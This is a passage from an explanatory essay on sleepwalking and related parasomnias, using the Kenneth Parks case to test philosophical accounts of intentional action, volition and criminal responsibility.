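# Sleepwalking and other sleep behavior as a test of what counts as intentional action

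## Sleepwalking, related sleep disorders and the case of Kenneth Parks

Sleepwalking is a sleep disorder in which a person gets out of bed and does things, sometimes complicated ones, without fully waking up. A sleepwalker may unlock a door, make breakfast or, very rarely, drive a car, and afterwards have no memory of it and no idea why it happened. Sleepwalking is one of the parasomnias, which are unwanted behaviors and experiences that occur during sleep or partial waking. Doctors study parasomnias mainly to treat them and prevent injuries. Philosophers and lawyers also ask whether a sleepwalker does things on purpose, as people do when awake. The answer depends partly on what happens during an episode and partly on what an intentional action is.

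### Sleep and its disorders

Sleepers alternate through the night between two main kinds of sleep, NREM (non-rapid eye movement) and REM (rapid eye movement). In NREM sleep, the brain's electrical activity slows down. In its deepest stage, electrodes on the scalp pick up slow waves, which are large swings in voltage that recur about one to four times a second. Sleepers are hardest to wake from this stage. In REM sleep, the eyes move rapidly and the muscles used for voluntary movement go slack. Psychiatric Times' *sleep related violence* reports that people woken from REM sleep describe a vivid, dream-like experience at least 80 percent of the time. Deep NREM sleep predominates in the first third of the night and REM sleep in the second half, so the time of night when a person starts to move about is a clue to which disorder they have.

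Disorders of arousal are incomplete awakenings from NREM sleep, usually from its deepest stage. Mainieri, Loddo and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis and Management of NREM Sleep Parasomnias in Children and Adults*, describe three forms. In a confusional arousal, the sleeper sits up in bed, looks around with a puzzled or blank expression, may mumble, and often goes back to sleep soon after. A sleep terror begins abruptly, often with a scream, a racing heart and sweating, and attempts to calm the person have little effect. In sleepwalking, the person leaves the bed with eyes wide open. Some sleepwalkers wander about the room; others dress, wash, get ready for school or urinate in the wrong place; a few move furniture, handle sharp objects or jump out of a window. Mainieri and colleagues treat the three forms as a continuum because most patients have more than one and some pass from one to another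 within a single episode. Partial awakenings can also lead to eating and sexual behavior, which clinicians call sleep-related eating disorder and sexsomnia.

REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD) has a different mechanism. Muscle paralysis normally keeps a dreamer still during REM sleep. In people with RBD that paralysis fails, and they talk, shout, punch or kick, often as if acting out a dream. Doctors typically see it in middle-aged and older men who have hurt themselves or a bed partner. The review *Awake or Sleeping?* (2023) gives a prevalence of 0.68 percent from a meta-analysis and 1.06 percent from a general-population study of middle-aged and older people that confirmed each diagnosis with an overnight recording. That study found about as many women as men with RBD, so men may outnumber women in clinics partly because of who gets hurt and who seeks help.

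Sleepwalking is more common in children than in adults. Stallman and Kohler (2016), in *Prevalence of Sleepwalking*, pooled 51 studies with just over 100,000 participants. They estimated that 6.9 percent of people sleepwalk at some point in their lives, and that 5.0 percent of children and 1.5 percent of adults had done so within the past year. These estimates are uncertain because the studies relied on questionnaires and interviews, and sleepwalkers often forget their episodes, so a person who lives alone may never find out. The studies also defined sleepwalking differently, and rates in the surveys of children ranged from under 1 percent to 40 percent. Confusional arousals appear to be even more common. The review *Sleep‐related disorders in children* reports them in about 17 percent of children between 3 and 13, and in 2.9 to 4.2 percent of people over 15.

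Most episodes recorded on video are brief and involve little movement. *Specific motor patterns of arousal disorders in adults* (Loddo, Sessagesimi and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 59 overnight recordings of 30 adults with a history of sleepwalking. The recordings contained 184 episodes, which lasted 33 seconds on average, and the patient got up and walked in only nine of them. *Clinical Features and Pathophysiology of Disorders of Arousal in Adults* (Baldini, Loddo and colleagues, 2019) examined 334 episodes from 45 patients. The patient moved only the head, the limbs or part of the trunk in 84 percent of episodes, sat up in 10 percent and walked in 5 percent. The 75 episodes in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (2024) lasted under 29 seconds on average and 108 seconds at most. No patient in that study left the bed, although the equipment allowed it.

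Patients describe more elaborate behavior at home. Of the 45 people whom Baldini and colleagues interviewed, 39 said that they got out of bed and wandered around, 15 had left the room and 6 had left the house at least once. Their actions included laying the table, packing luggage, hiding a watch, ringing a neighbor's doorbell and, in one case, looking for a fox inside the wardrobe. Just over half reported violent or injurious behavior, a category that covers tripping over the dog and falling out of bed as well as hitting someone. About a quarter of the patients described physical contact with another person, most of it aggressive, so roughness toward a bed partner is not rare among adults who reach a sleep clinic.

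Laboratory recordings probably make episodes look milder than they are, and patients' recollections probably make them look more dramatic. A night or two in a laboratory will usually miss a rare event, and patients are more likely to remember an episode that cracked a rib than one in which they only raised their heads. Clinic patients are also unrepresentative. Hrozanova, Morrison and Riha (2018) point out in *Adult NREM Parasomnias* that they tend to come because their episodes have become worse, last long or affect their families. Even in this group, the ordinary episode is short and simple. Philosophers mostly write about unusual cases, and the one they discuss most is among the most unusual.

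### The night of 23 May 1987

Kenneth Parks was 23 and lived in Ontario, Canada. He had lost money betting on horses and had stolen about $30,000 from his employer to cover the losses. He lost his job in March when his boss found out. His wife's parents, Barbara Ann and Denis Woods, knew about his troubles and stood by him. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant." The family had planned a supper for 24 May, where Parks was going to discuss his problems and how he meant to solve them.

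One of Parks's lawyers, Edwardh (2004), describes the night before that supper in detail in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*. Late in the evening of 23 May Parks lay down on the couch to watch television, and fell asleep between one and two in the morning. Some time later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. He drove 23 km to his parents-in-law's house, mostly by highway, a trip that usually took him ten to fifteen minutes. He let himself in with his own key, carrying a tire iron from the car.

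Denis Woods woke with someone's hands around his neck, called out to his wife, Barbara Ann, and passed out. The couple's children, asleep upstairs, woke to a woman's screams and then animal-like grunting. They heard footsteps coming up the stairs and shut themselves in a bedroom, then heard the footsteps go back down. Denis survived, but Barbara Ann died of her injuries, which included five stab wounds and a fractured skull.

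At 4:45 a.m. Parks walked into a police station with severed tendons and cuts to the bone on both hands. He told the staff he had just killed two people. One officer later described his tone as one of amazement and realization. On the way to the hospital he repeatedly asked why he had killed them, and hospital staff overheard him ask himself, "How could I drive there and not know?"

The Crown, as the prosecution is called in Canada, charged Parks with first-degree murder and attempted murder. His defense was automatism, which in law means roughly that he behaved without conscious control. Five medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the Crown called nobody to contradict them. In May 1988 the jury acquitted him of murder. Later that year a judge acquitted him of attempting to murder his father-in-law, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the acquittal in 1990.

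When the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, the dispute was about what kind of acquittal Parks should have. If sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind," a legal category with a medical component, the proper verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity, and the state could then have confined him. If it was not, he went free. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the judges dismissed the Crown's appeal and let the full acquittal stand. Two of the eight dissented in part because they would have sent the case back to the trial judge to consider an order requiring Parks to keep the peace. The judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them and left open the possibility that sleepwalking might count as a disease of the mind in another case. In England, the Court of Appeal had already upheld an insanity verdict in 1991 for a man named Burgess, who fell asleep while watching a video and struck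 a friend on the head with the video recorder.

Almost nothing about Parks's night is typical of sleepwalking. Mainieri and colleagues mention sleep driving only as something doctors have reported in prolonged cases. Roger Broughton, a sleep specialist who testified for the defense, said that aggression in sleepwalkers is quite rare and that he had dealt with perhaps five or six cases at his laboratory. He knew of no sleepwalker who had been seriously violent more than once. Surveys of clinic patients suggest that minor aggression is more common than he said, but a long drive followed by a killing is still extraordinary.

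### Action, intention and blame

The ruling quickly drew criticism from lawyers. Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the Chief Justice had passed over the most puzzling feature of the case. Parks drove across a busy highway to a particular house instead of attacking whoever was nearby. They asked what directed that drive if his mind did not. The question is fair, but Parks had driven the route many times, and a person might follow a well-practiced routine a long way with little supervision. That leaves open whether following such a routine would amount to his *doing* something.

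It is easy to confuse the questions of whether Parks acted, whether he acted intentionally, and whether he is to blame. The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether he was guilty, and it did so by applying the doctrine that only a voluntary act can be a crime. A reader can accept that Parks deserved no punishment and still wonder whether he acted at all that night, and whether he did so intentionally.

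Most philosophical discussion of the first two questions starts from work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. Davidson's test is that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* illustrates this with a light switch. You come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar. This single event is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar", because you had no idea that anyone was there. The first description is enough to make the event an action, so alerting the burglar is something you did, though unintentionally. If you had instead alerted the burglar with a sneeze you could not hold back, the sneeze would not have been your action, because it would not have been intentional under any description.

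On the standard theory, which also goes back to Davidson, the flick of the switch is intentional because of what caused it. You wanted to see, you believed that the switch would turn on the light, and this desire and belief caused your hand to move. They must also cause the movement in the right way, which excludes flukes where a desire sets off a movement by some accidental route. Many philosophers now add intentions to the list of causes, since they doubt that an intention is just a desire plus a belief. Some reject the causal theory altogether. Philosophers agree more widely that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are closely connected.

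The test is rather easy to pass in Parks's case. If he turned the key in the ignition because he wanted the car to start, then he acted, whatever else was wrong with his state of mind. To show that he performed no action at all, one would have to show that nothing he did between leaving the couch and waking was intentional under any description. The test also applies to each event separately, so the driving might count as an action even if the stabbing did not. An event can also be intentional under a description that would surprise an onlooker. If Parks had thought he was fighting off an attacker (nothing in the record shows that he did), he would, in his own confused view, have intentionally struck an attacker, but he would not have intentionally struck his mother-in-law.

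However, the test relies on a disputed assumption that every action is intentional under some description. It therefore doesn't count purposeful behavior as action if that behavior is intentional under no description, and some philosophers think such behavior is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument that simple organisms can be agents without having beliefs, desires or intentions in any full sense, and that some human behavior is best understood in the same way. On this view, Davidson described an important kind of agency but not the only kind. Someone who holds this view can say that Parks acted but intended nothing, which Davidson's test rules out.

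Whether someone is to blame is a separate question from whether they acted intentionally. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that someone else has mislabeled gives the injection intentionally, but may be blameless if the patient dies as a result. A driver who ignores an hour of drowsiness, falls asleep and hits a cyclist performs no action at the moment of the collision, but may be very much to blame because he chose to keep driving. So the acquittal of Parks, even if it was just, does not show that he did not act, and proof that he acted intentionally would not show that the jury was wrong.

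When people are awake, complex and well-aimed behavior nearly always comes with ordinary awareness of what they are doing, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes the behavior an action. The Parks case is useful because, on the evidence the courts accepted, he behaved in complex ways without normal waking awareness. How much awareness of some other kind he had and which parts of a sleepwalker's brain are awake are separate questions.

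Philosophers hold three views about people in his condition. Some think sleepwalkers do not act at all, even though their bodies carry out complicated movements. Others think they pursue goals and correct their behavior as they go, but without intending anything. Still others think they act intentionally and for their own reasons, however badly they understand where they are and whom they are with.

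## The view that sleepwalkers do not act

Philosophers who deny that sleepwalkers act put sleepwalking in the same class as seizures. In both, they say, the body moves, sometimes with terrible results, but the person does nothing. Criminal lawyers have long classified sleepwalking this way. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined a voluntary act as a movement of the body that follows a volition, or act of will. The legal text *§ 9.02 Voluntary Act* lists reflexes, spasms, convulsions and movements during sleep as examples of movements outside his definition.

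Sleepwalking is more complicated than a spasm, but even well-aimed movement is not always something a person does. In *Doing without deliberation*, the philosophers Levy and Bayne (2004) give the example of reaching for a target that suddenly moves. Your hand can start to follow the target before you are aware that it has moved, so a process inside you makes the correction, rather than you. Someone who denies that sleepwalkers act can think of a whole sleepwalking episode as a much larger correction of that kind.

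### Hart and Moore

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote in "Acts of Will and Responsibility" (1968) that the movements of an unconscious person are "not part of any action the agent takes himself to be doing." When you cross the kitchen to make tea, you take yourself to be making tea, and your steps are part of that action. On Hart's account, a sleepwalker's steps are not part of any such action. Kenneth Parks seems to fit this account because he asked at the hospital how he could have driven to his parents-in-law's house and not known, but he asked this afterwards, and Hart's test concerns what a person takes himself to be doing at the time.

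The test also gives a different result for some other sleepwalkers. One patient whom Baldini and colleagues interviewed had looked for a fox inside the wardrobe. The patient apparently thought they were doing something, and opening the wardrobe was part of it. This doesn't refute Hart, who was writing about unconscious people, but it suggests that his account may not cover every sleepwalker.

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, developed a more detailed theory in *Act and Crime* (1993), which holds that an action is a bodily movement caused by a volition. In *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility*, Audi explains that Moore's volitions are intentions of the simplest kind, such as the intention that one's arm go up. They come last in the chain of causes, after the desires, beliefs and intentions of the standard theory. Once you want tea and intend to go to the kitchen for it, a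 series of volitions moves your legs. Moore thinks that wants and beliefs cannot produce the movement alone because they conflict (you also want to stay in bed), and something has to settle the conflict. He also uses volitions to answer Wittgenstein's question: what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm? Audi agrees that volitions could be what is left over but objects that Moore has not ruled out the best alternatives. He suggests that Moore should treat a volition as a kind of *trying*, since trying is an event and can set off a movement, whereas an intention is a state that a person can be in for years without anything happening.

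So far, nothing in the theory excludes sleepwalkers, since a sleeper might have simple intentions to move her legs without knowing it. Moore allows for something similar in waking life. People learning to speak or play an instrument have to attend to their movements at first, and he supposes that the same volitions go on causing those movements long after awareness of them has faded. He excludes sleepwalkers by further claiming that when someone is unconscious, the processes inside them that produce movement are not *their* willing. On his view, this separates an unconscious sleepwalker from a pianist who has stopped noticing her fingers but is still awake. The claim needs a separate argument, because a theory of volitions does not provide one.

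In *More on 'Act and Crime'*, a reply to his critics, Moore argues that the state should punish people because they deserve it and only as much as they deserve, and that nobody can work out what sleepwalkers deserve without asking whether sleepwalking is an action. Bernard Williams, in *The actus reus of Dr. Caligari*, doubted that the philosophy of action could always give the law a definite answer. Child (2020), in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*, defends the rule that crimes require voluntary conduct without tying it to any general theory of action. If the rule can be defended this way, courts can keep acquitting sleepwalkers for lack of a voluntary act, and those acquittals are not evidence that Moore is right about what an action is.

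### Bayne's argument against unconscious volition

In *Against Unconscious Volition*, published twenty years after his paper with Levy, Bayne (2024) gave an argument of the kind that Moore needs. Bayne considered whether a volition can ever be unconscious. He does not mention sleepwalking, so applying his argument to sleepwalkers is an inference.

Bayne uses "volition" to mean, roughly, a mental representation that starts and guides a movement. Unlike an intention in the usual sense, a volition exists only while it is doing this. Your intention to visit your parents on Sunday lasts through a night of deep sleep, even though it has no effect during that time. Parks presumably still intended, while he slept, to go to the family supper the next day. That would not show that he willed the drive, because an intention has to give rise to a volition before it can move anyone.

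The argument has three premises:

1. Volition is a personal-level phenomenon, which means that it belongs to the whole person and not to some process inside the person.
2. Anything at the personal level must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

It follows that there are no unconscious volitions. Bayne illustrates the personal level with a walk along a beach. Deciding to take the walk is something you do, while the computations that steer you between the boulders just happen inside you. He calls a state "conscious" if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with feeling a pain. He thinks that willing a movement has its own experience, though usually a faint one, because people attend to the glass they are picking up and not to the act of picking it up.

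Bayne takes the phrase "central coordinating agency" from the philosopher Ian Phillips. It refers to a person's capacity to bring what they perceive, believe, want and intend to bear on one another and on what they do. Suppose you reach for a mug, remember that it has just come out of the microwave, and pull back your hand. Your knowledge that the mug is hot has changed your plan to drink. A representation contributes to central coordinating agency if it can take part directly in this kind of interaction.

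Bayne requires only that it *can* take part, because people often fail to connect things they know. He describes a father who drives to work with his mind on his job and leaves his small son asleep in a hot car. The father was aware of parking and walking away, so his behavior belonged to him, but his intention to look after the boy never came to mind when it should have.

Bayne contrasts this with the anarchic hand, a condition that follows certain brain injuries. One of the patient's hands grasps doorknobs or grabs a steering wheel against their wishes, or lifts a cup of tea they know is too hot to drink. Some representation of a goal must be guiding the hand, but the patient's knowledge has no effect on it, and they have to hold it down with the other hand. A man who breaks his diet by reaching for a doughnut differs because he would stop if told it was poisonous. Bayne concludes that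 a representation that starts and guides a movement is a volition only if it is also suitably connected with the rest of what the person believes and intends.

Bayne's argument implies that if a sleepwalker is unconscious, no volition moves her legs. To conclude that she does not act, one must also assume, as Moore does, that every action involves a volition. Bayne does not argue for this in the chapter, and he even calls what the anarchic hand does a kind of agency, though not a volitional kind. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still think that sleepwalkers act in some lesser way.

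### How well the premises hold up

Bayne calls it self-evident that volition belongs to the personal level, which is hard to dispute if "volition" means a person's own willing. But some scientists use the word more broadly. Bayne quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, who defines volition as a capacity for action that arises from within, especially goal-directed action, and says that humans share it with some other animals. A sleepwalker who gets out of bed when nothing in the room prompts her might have volition in that sense. (The anarchic hand would not, because the sight or touch of an object sets it off.) Bayne would reply that the movement must come from the person, not just from somewhere in the person's brain. That is a fair reply, but the dispute is then about whether the sleepwalker's goals are connected with the rest of her mind.

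It is much harder to tell whether a sleepwalker's goals are cut off from central coordination than it is to tell this about the goals behind an anarchic hand's movements. A patient with an anarchic hand is awake and complains about it, so anyone can compare what the movements are aimed at with what the patient wants. A sleepwalker is not awake to object. Parks got on well with his wife's parents and would presumably have been horrified by what he was doing if he had been awake. Perhaps his goals that night were cut off from central coordination, as Bayne's argument would suggest. Or perhaps some coordination continued, but without access to most of his memories and values. Both descriptions fit the facts of the drive and the attack, but only the first makes his behavior like that of the anarchic hand.

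The claim that only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency is the most doubtful of the three. Bayne supports it with an analogy from perception. Sights and sounds that people do not consciously notice can speed up or slow down mental processing, but people cannot reason with such information or weigh it against their plans. In a phrase he borrows from Ned Block, experience seems to "grease the wheels" of access to information, and he thinks it does the same for willing. However, the analogy could hold if experience only made access easier, so it does not show that access is impossible without experience.

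Automatic writing, an example in Levy and Bayne, also gives reason to doubt this premise. People who do it have no sense that they are moving the hand. Yet what the hand writes comes in some sense from their intentions, and unlike the patient with an anarchic hand, they do not have to fight it. Their intentions therefore seem to shape a movement they do not experience willing. Bayne could answer that the connection is indirect, since he says only that unconscious representations cannot contribute *directly*. But that answer depends on what counts as a direct contribution, which he doesn't explain.

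### Pacing, doodling and driving on autopilot

People who are wide awake also seem to do many things without consciously willing them, such as pacing while thinking about something else, doodling during meetings and tapping their fingers. Skilled performers are often said to do best when they stop thinking about what they are doing. If these are actions and no conscious volition produces them, Bayne's conclusion is false. People also tie their laces and talk with little or no idea of the precise movements involved, which Child points out is a related problem for any theory that treats bodily movements as the basic things people intend.

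Bayne replies that faint awareness is still awareness. Someone who paces while lost in thought is aware of pacing in the background, and would stop if they noticed a venomous snake in the corner. Experts likewise know what they are doing without having to attend to it. He argues that practice changes the size of the unit that a person wills. A learner driver may have to will each movement of the foot on the clutch, while an experienced driver wills the turn into the next street. The foot movements have become processes inside the driver, but the turn is as conscious as the learner's clumsy efforts were.

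This helps to answer the objection that Parks did act, since most drivers cover familiar roads without thinking about it. Levy and Bayne argue that the ordinary driver is conscious, even if not of each turn of the wheel, and takes conscious control at once when something unexpected happens. They call sleepwalking a "global automatism" because it disrupts consciousness as a whole. They suggest that when something interrupts a person in that state, conscious control does not return, and the person is left confused while internal processes continue to control their behavior. If they are right, Parks's drive resembled an ordinary commute only superficially. Their evidence is thin, though, because they rely on the published case report about Parks himself for what happens when something frustrates a sleepwalker's behavior.

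Bayne's reply also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to argue that sleepwalkers do not act. He discusses David Armstrong's well-known example of a long-distance truck driver who suddenly "comes to" and cannot remember the last stretch of road. Bayne suggests that the driver may have been aware of driving all along, and that the experience left little trace in memory. If so, a sleepwalker who remembers nothing in the morning may also have been aware of what she was doing. It would be inconsistent to explain the truck driver's forgetting this way and then treat Parks's forgetting as proof that he was unconscious.

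### Mele and Rosenthal on unconscious volitions

The philosophers Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal both think that volitions can be unconscious, and they appeal to experiments that Benjamin Libet published in the 1980s. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they first became aware of the decision or urge to move. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity, measured at the scalp, that precedes spontaneous movements. The build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of their decision only about 200 milliseconds before it. Rosenthal suggests that the volition is present from the start of the build-up and becomes conscious some 350 milliseconds later. Mele argues that the results are less of a threat to free will once we accept that the intention to do something right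 now need not be conscious.

Bayne offers two other explanations of the readiness potential. It might reflect an urge to move, which a person may or may not act on. Researchers find the readiness potential by averaging many recordings backwards from the moment of movement, so they don't know how often the same build-up occurs with no movement after it (a point Bayne credits to Mele himself). The readiness potential might instead reflect no mental state at all. Aaron Schurger and his colleagues argue that the apparent build-up is an artifact of lining up recordings by the moment when brain activity crosses a threshold, and that it may play no significant part in causing the movement.

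Even on Rosenthal's reading, Libet's results would give little support to the idea that sleepwalkers have volitions. Libet's subjects were awake, and on that reading each volition became conscious before the wrist moved. In a case like Parks's, the volitions would have to stay unconscious throughout the drive.

Rosenthal also has a more general and more relevant argument, based on his view that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, roughly by having a thought about it. Since the state and the thought are separate, any mental state, including a volition, can occur without the thought. On this theory, a sleepwalker could will every step without having any thoughts about willing it. Bayne answers that people may be "conscious of" their conscious states only in the sense in which they smile their smiles, which does not require a second mental act directed at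 the first. He adds that the best scientific versions of Rosenthal's idea concern relations between processes inside the brain, so they do not straightforwardly imply that a person can will something unconsciously. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on the unsettled question of which theory of consciousness is true.

Bayne also considers why we should doubt that volitions can be unconscious if beliefs and desires can be. He answers that beliefs and desires are standing states, which last while a person thinks about other things, whereas volitions are brief events like pains and judgments. He suspects that unconscious pains and judgments are just as dubious as unconscious volitions. This will probably not persuade readers who find it natural to talk of unconscious judgments.

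### Whether sleepwalkers are unconscious

Even if all of Bayne's premises are true, they count against volition only in people who are unconscious. Whether sleepwalkers are unconscious is a factual question, and Levy and Bayne left it open in their earlier paper. They wrote that people in a global automatism might be completely unconscious, might be conscious of less than usual, or might have a clouded kind of consciousness. They also suggested that sleepwalking may come from a state like dreaming in NREM sleep, in which people carry out plans with little awareness of their surroundings and a poor grasp of what their actions mean. If that is right, Bayne's argument does not rule out volition in sleepwalkers.

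It would not follow that sleepwalkers have volitions. Bayne requires the representation that guides the movement to be conscious, and a sleepwalker might dream of walking along a beach while an unconscious process, unrelated to the dream, steered her down the stairs. The patient who looked for a fox is more likely to have willed something, because the search the patient described matches what the patient's body did. Sleepwalkers may differ in this respect, and so may episodes in the same person, so the claim that sleepwalkers do not act could be true of only some episodes.

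## The view that sleepwalkers pursue goals without acting intentionally

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain use whatever objects a doctor puts in front of them. If the doctor puts down a pair of glasses, the patient puts them on. If the doctor puts down a second pair, the patient puts those on too, without taking off the first. Neurologists call this utilization behavior. In *A will of one's own*, a companion to their paper on automatism, Levy and Bayne (2004) argue that these patients really are doing something, since they control their movements and get the glasses onto their faces. But the sight of the glasses triggers the behavior, and the patient has no plan that calls for two pairs. Levy and Bayne think that Kenneth Parks was in a similar position. He responded to the road in a controlled way, but what he did depended more on his surroundings than on his plans.

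The comparison suggests a view on which sleepwalkers do more than a person having a seizure but less than a person acting intentionally. Their behavior is goal-directed, meaning it is organized around an outcome and adjusted to reach it. A sleepwalker may step around a chair and continue to the bathroom, but on this view she does not intend to get there.

Levy and Bayne put this somewhat differently. They call the movements of patients with utilization behavior "intentional" as well as goal-directed, apparently because some goal controls them. Their main interest is blame. On the standard causal theory, control by a goal is not enough to make a movement intentional, so anyone who thinks that sleepwalkers have goals but no intentions needs to explain why their behavior doesn't have the right kind of cause.

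### Schopp and ordinary human activity

The legal scholar Robert Schopp gave an early explanation in *Automatism*, a chapter of his book on criminal responsibility (Schopp 1991). He argues that a defendant who pleads automatism is claiming that the prosecution has failed to prove a voluntary act. As Levy and Bayne explain, he allows that a sleepwalker's wants and beliefs may cause what she does, but not "in the manner characteristic of ordinary human activity." She is unaware of how the act conflicts with her other desires, her moral beliefs and her picture of herself. Parks may have wanted to get to the house and believed that the car would take him there, but on Schopp's account he was unaware that attacking the people inside went against nearly everything else he cared about.

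Levy and Bayne find this promising but object that ordinary human activity is too varied to serve as a standard. They describe three people who act without thinking. Tim drives his new Volvo into an embankment to avoid a child he has barely noticed. Janice hears a cry for help in a dark alley and runs toward it, though on reflection she would have done something safer. Neil sees the man in front of him drop a fifty-dollar bill and pockets it before considering what to do. None of the three checks the act against their other desires, yet we praise Tim and Janice and blame Neil. An explanation of what is wrong with Parks's behavior should not apply equally to Neil's.

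To find the difference, Levy and Bayne distinguish four forms of agency:

- In deliberative agency, a person weighs up reasons in the light of their values and beliefs, like someone who considers for weeks whether to defraud an employer and then does it.
- In conscious agency, a person doesn't deliberate but knows what they are doing and why. Janice and Neil arguably belong here.
- In automatic agency, a person is awake but has little or no experience of doing this particular thing. An experienced driver on a familiar road is the usual example, and Tim may be another.
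- In automatistic agency, a person does something complex without being fully conscious of doing it. This covers sleepwalking, some epileptic seizures and the anarchic hand.

Levy and Bayne suspect that these forms have no sharp boundary between them, and point out that a single behavior can involve both conscious and automatic processes.

### What happens when something gets in the way

Automatic and automatistic agency can look the same when nothing goes wrong. A commuter thinking about a meeting and a sleepwalker driving a car might both keep to their lane and brake at a red light. According to Levy and Bayne, the difference is that only the commuter would return to conscious control on meeting an obstacle.

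Levy and Bayne say that even before the commuter met an obstacle, she was monitoring the drive indirectly, because she was ready to take over if necessary. Her plan to get to work also still guided the drive, although she wasn't thinking about it. So it is natural to say that she drove to work intentionally. A sleepwalker might make exactly the same turns and gear changes, but without the readiness to take over and perhaps without the plan.

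The contrast matters because automatic behavior is often intentional. Lumer's *Automatic Actions* (2017) examines several mechanisms that produce it, including mimicry, various kinds of habit, and advance decisions to respond to a cue in a certain way. By the standard causal test, all but one of these mechanisms produce intentional behavior. The exception is habits that people acquire naturally, and Lumer thinks people can be responsible even for those. If this is right, we cannot conclude that Parks intended nothing just because he drove automatically.

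Wigley (2007), in *Automaticity, consciousness and moral responsibility*, argues that the difference is that people who are awake can arrange in advance what will start an automatic routine and what will interrupt it. For example, a driver can resolve to watch for children near the school and then let her mind wander. Someone in an automatism has no such arrangement in place. Wigley concludes that we can sometimes hold people responsible for what they do automatically, because it may reflect the quality of their will.

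Parks is a slightly awkward case for this proposal because, while awake, he had planned to visit his parents-in-law later that day. Perhaps the plan helped to set off the drive many hours too early. But he had not arranged to go in the middle of the night, or for anything to stop him if he did. If the plan contributed, it did so in the kind of accidental way that the standard theory excludes, which is close to Schopp's view. Tim is a more serious problem. Levy and Bayne had already pointed out that some automatic reactions are innate, so not all automatic reactions can get their standing from something the person set up earlier.

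### Levy's account of action scripts

Neither the obstacle contrast nor Wigley's proposal explains why a sleepwalker cannot take over. Levy tried to explain this in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) sets out his argument in detail. Levy starts from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On this theory, the mind contains many specialized systems, and information is conscious when it is broadcast to a wide range of them. If you smell smoke while reading and the information stays in one system, you might wrinkle your nose and read on, but if your brain broadcasts it, you can remember the pan you left on the stove, work out what to do and give up your plan to finish the chapter.

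Consciousness in this sense is a matter of what information a person can use, whereas Bayne's argument against unconscious volition was about how willing feels. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) defends the emphasis on information by arguing that people have an excuse when they are unaware of what they are doing, whatever their experience feels like. Levy therefore has to show that important facts, such as whose house it was, did not reach the rest of Parks's mind, but he doesn't have to settle whether Parks felt anything during the drive.

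Levy proposes that people can do something as complicated as driving without this kind of broadcast by following action scripts, which are chains of learned movements. When you learn to change gear, you practice a series of movements until each one triggers the next. After that, the right stimulus is enough to start the series, which runs "ballistically to completion," in Levy's phrase. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, cite evidence that large areas of the cortex are active while people learn a skill and much smaller areas once they have mastered it. So people may need to be conscious to learn a script but not to run it.

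Drivers learn to respond to bends, traffic lights and the brake lights of the car in front, so their scripts are sensitive to some of what they see and hear. But Levy thinks that a script responds only to what training has built into it, even when the person would immediately see that something else was important if they were aware of it. Parks had not learned a driving routine that stops when it is the middle of the night and nobody is expecting a visit. Levy argues that this fact could have made a difference only by reaching the systems that hold Parks's plans and his knowledge of other people, and that Parks would have had to be conscious of it for that to happen.

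### The stabbing

The drive is much easier for Levy to explain than the stabbing. Shoes, a jacket, a car and a familiar road could each prompt the next step in a well-practiced routine. Levy accepts that the stabbing was not a reflex, that mental states with content caused it, and that Parks used the knife in the way that people use knives. But he thinks that these states were low-level motor representations, and that Parks's beliefs as a person did not drive his behavior. A motor representation might specify how to grip a handle and move an arm without being connected to the belief that the woman in front of him is his wife's mother.

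Levy adds that Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. Her voice may well have reached his ears, but if his brain did not broadcast what she was saying, that information could not interact with his affection for her or his belief that killing is wrong.

Killing a relative is not a well-practiced routine, so Levy also needs to explain how the violence started. He suggests that something may interrupt a script and that the sleepwalker then takes the interruption for a threat. This does not fit the attack on Denis Woods very well, because he woke to find hands already around his neck and so had not been blocking Parks. Parks had also brought a tire iron in from the car, which is not part of a normal visit. Perhaps something had already gone wrong with the routine, but that is a guess. The proposal may fit the attack on Barbara Ann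 Woods better, because her husband had called out to her and she might have tried to intervene.

Taking something for a threat sounds a lot like *believing* that it is one, and if Parks struck out because he believed he was under attack, he acted intentionally under that description. Levy would have to say instead that a process inside Parks registered the threat, much as a process inside you registers a ball flying at your face and makes you duck. That is plausible for a single blow but less so for a series of them.

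### Whether scripts can explain a long drive

Long drives by sleepwalkers are one of the main reasons for doubting that people need consciousness to respond to reasons. Shepherd and Levy reply that the drivers were relying on scripts they had learned while conscious. Caruso disagrees with Levy about how often ordinary people are responsible for what they do, but in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible than We Think* (2015) he agrees that action scripts guided Parks's behavior.

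This explains well how Parks could steer, brake and change lanes, even if he met other cars and had to stop at traffic lights, but it explains less well how he got to that particular house. The junctions on a familiar route usually lead to other familiar places too, such as a shop or a friend's home, so the same driver turns left at a junction on some days and right on others. The sight of the junction therefore cannot by itself determine which way he turns. Something had to keep Parks heading for one destination for the whole trip.

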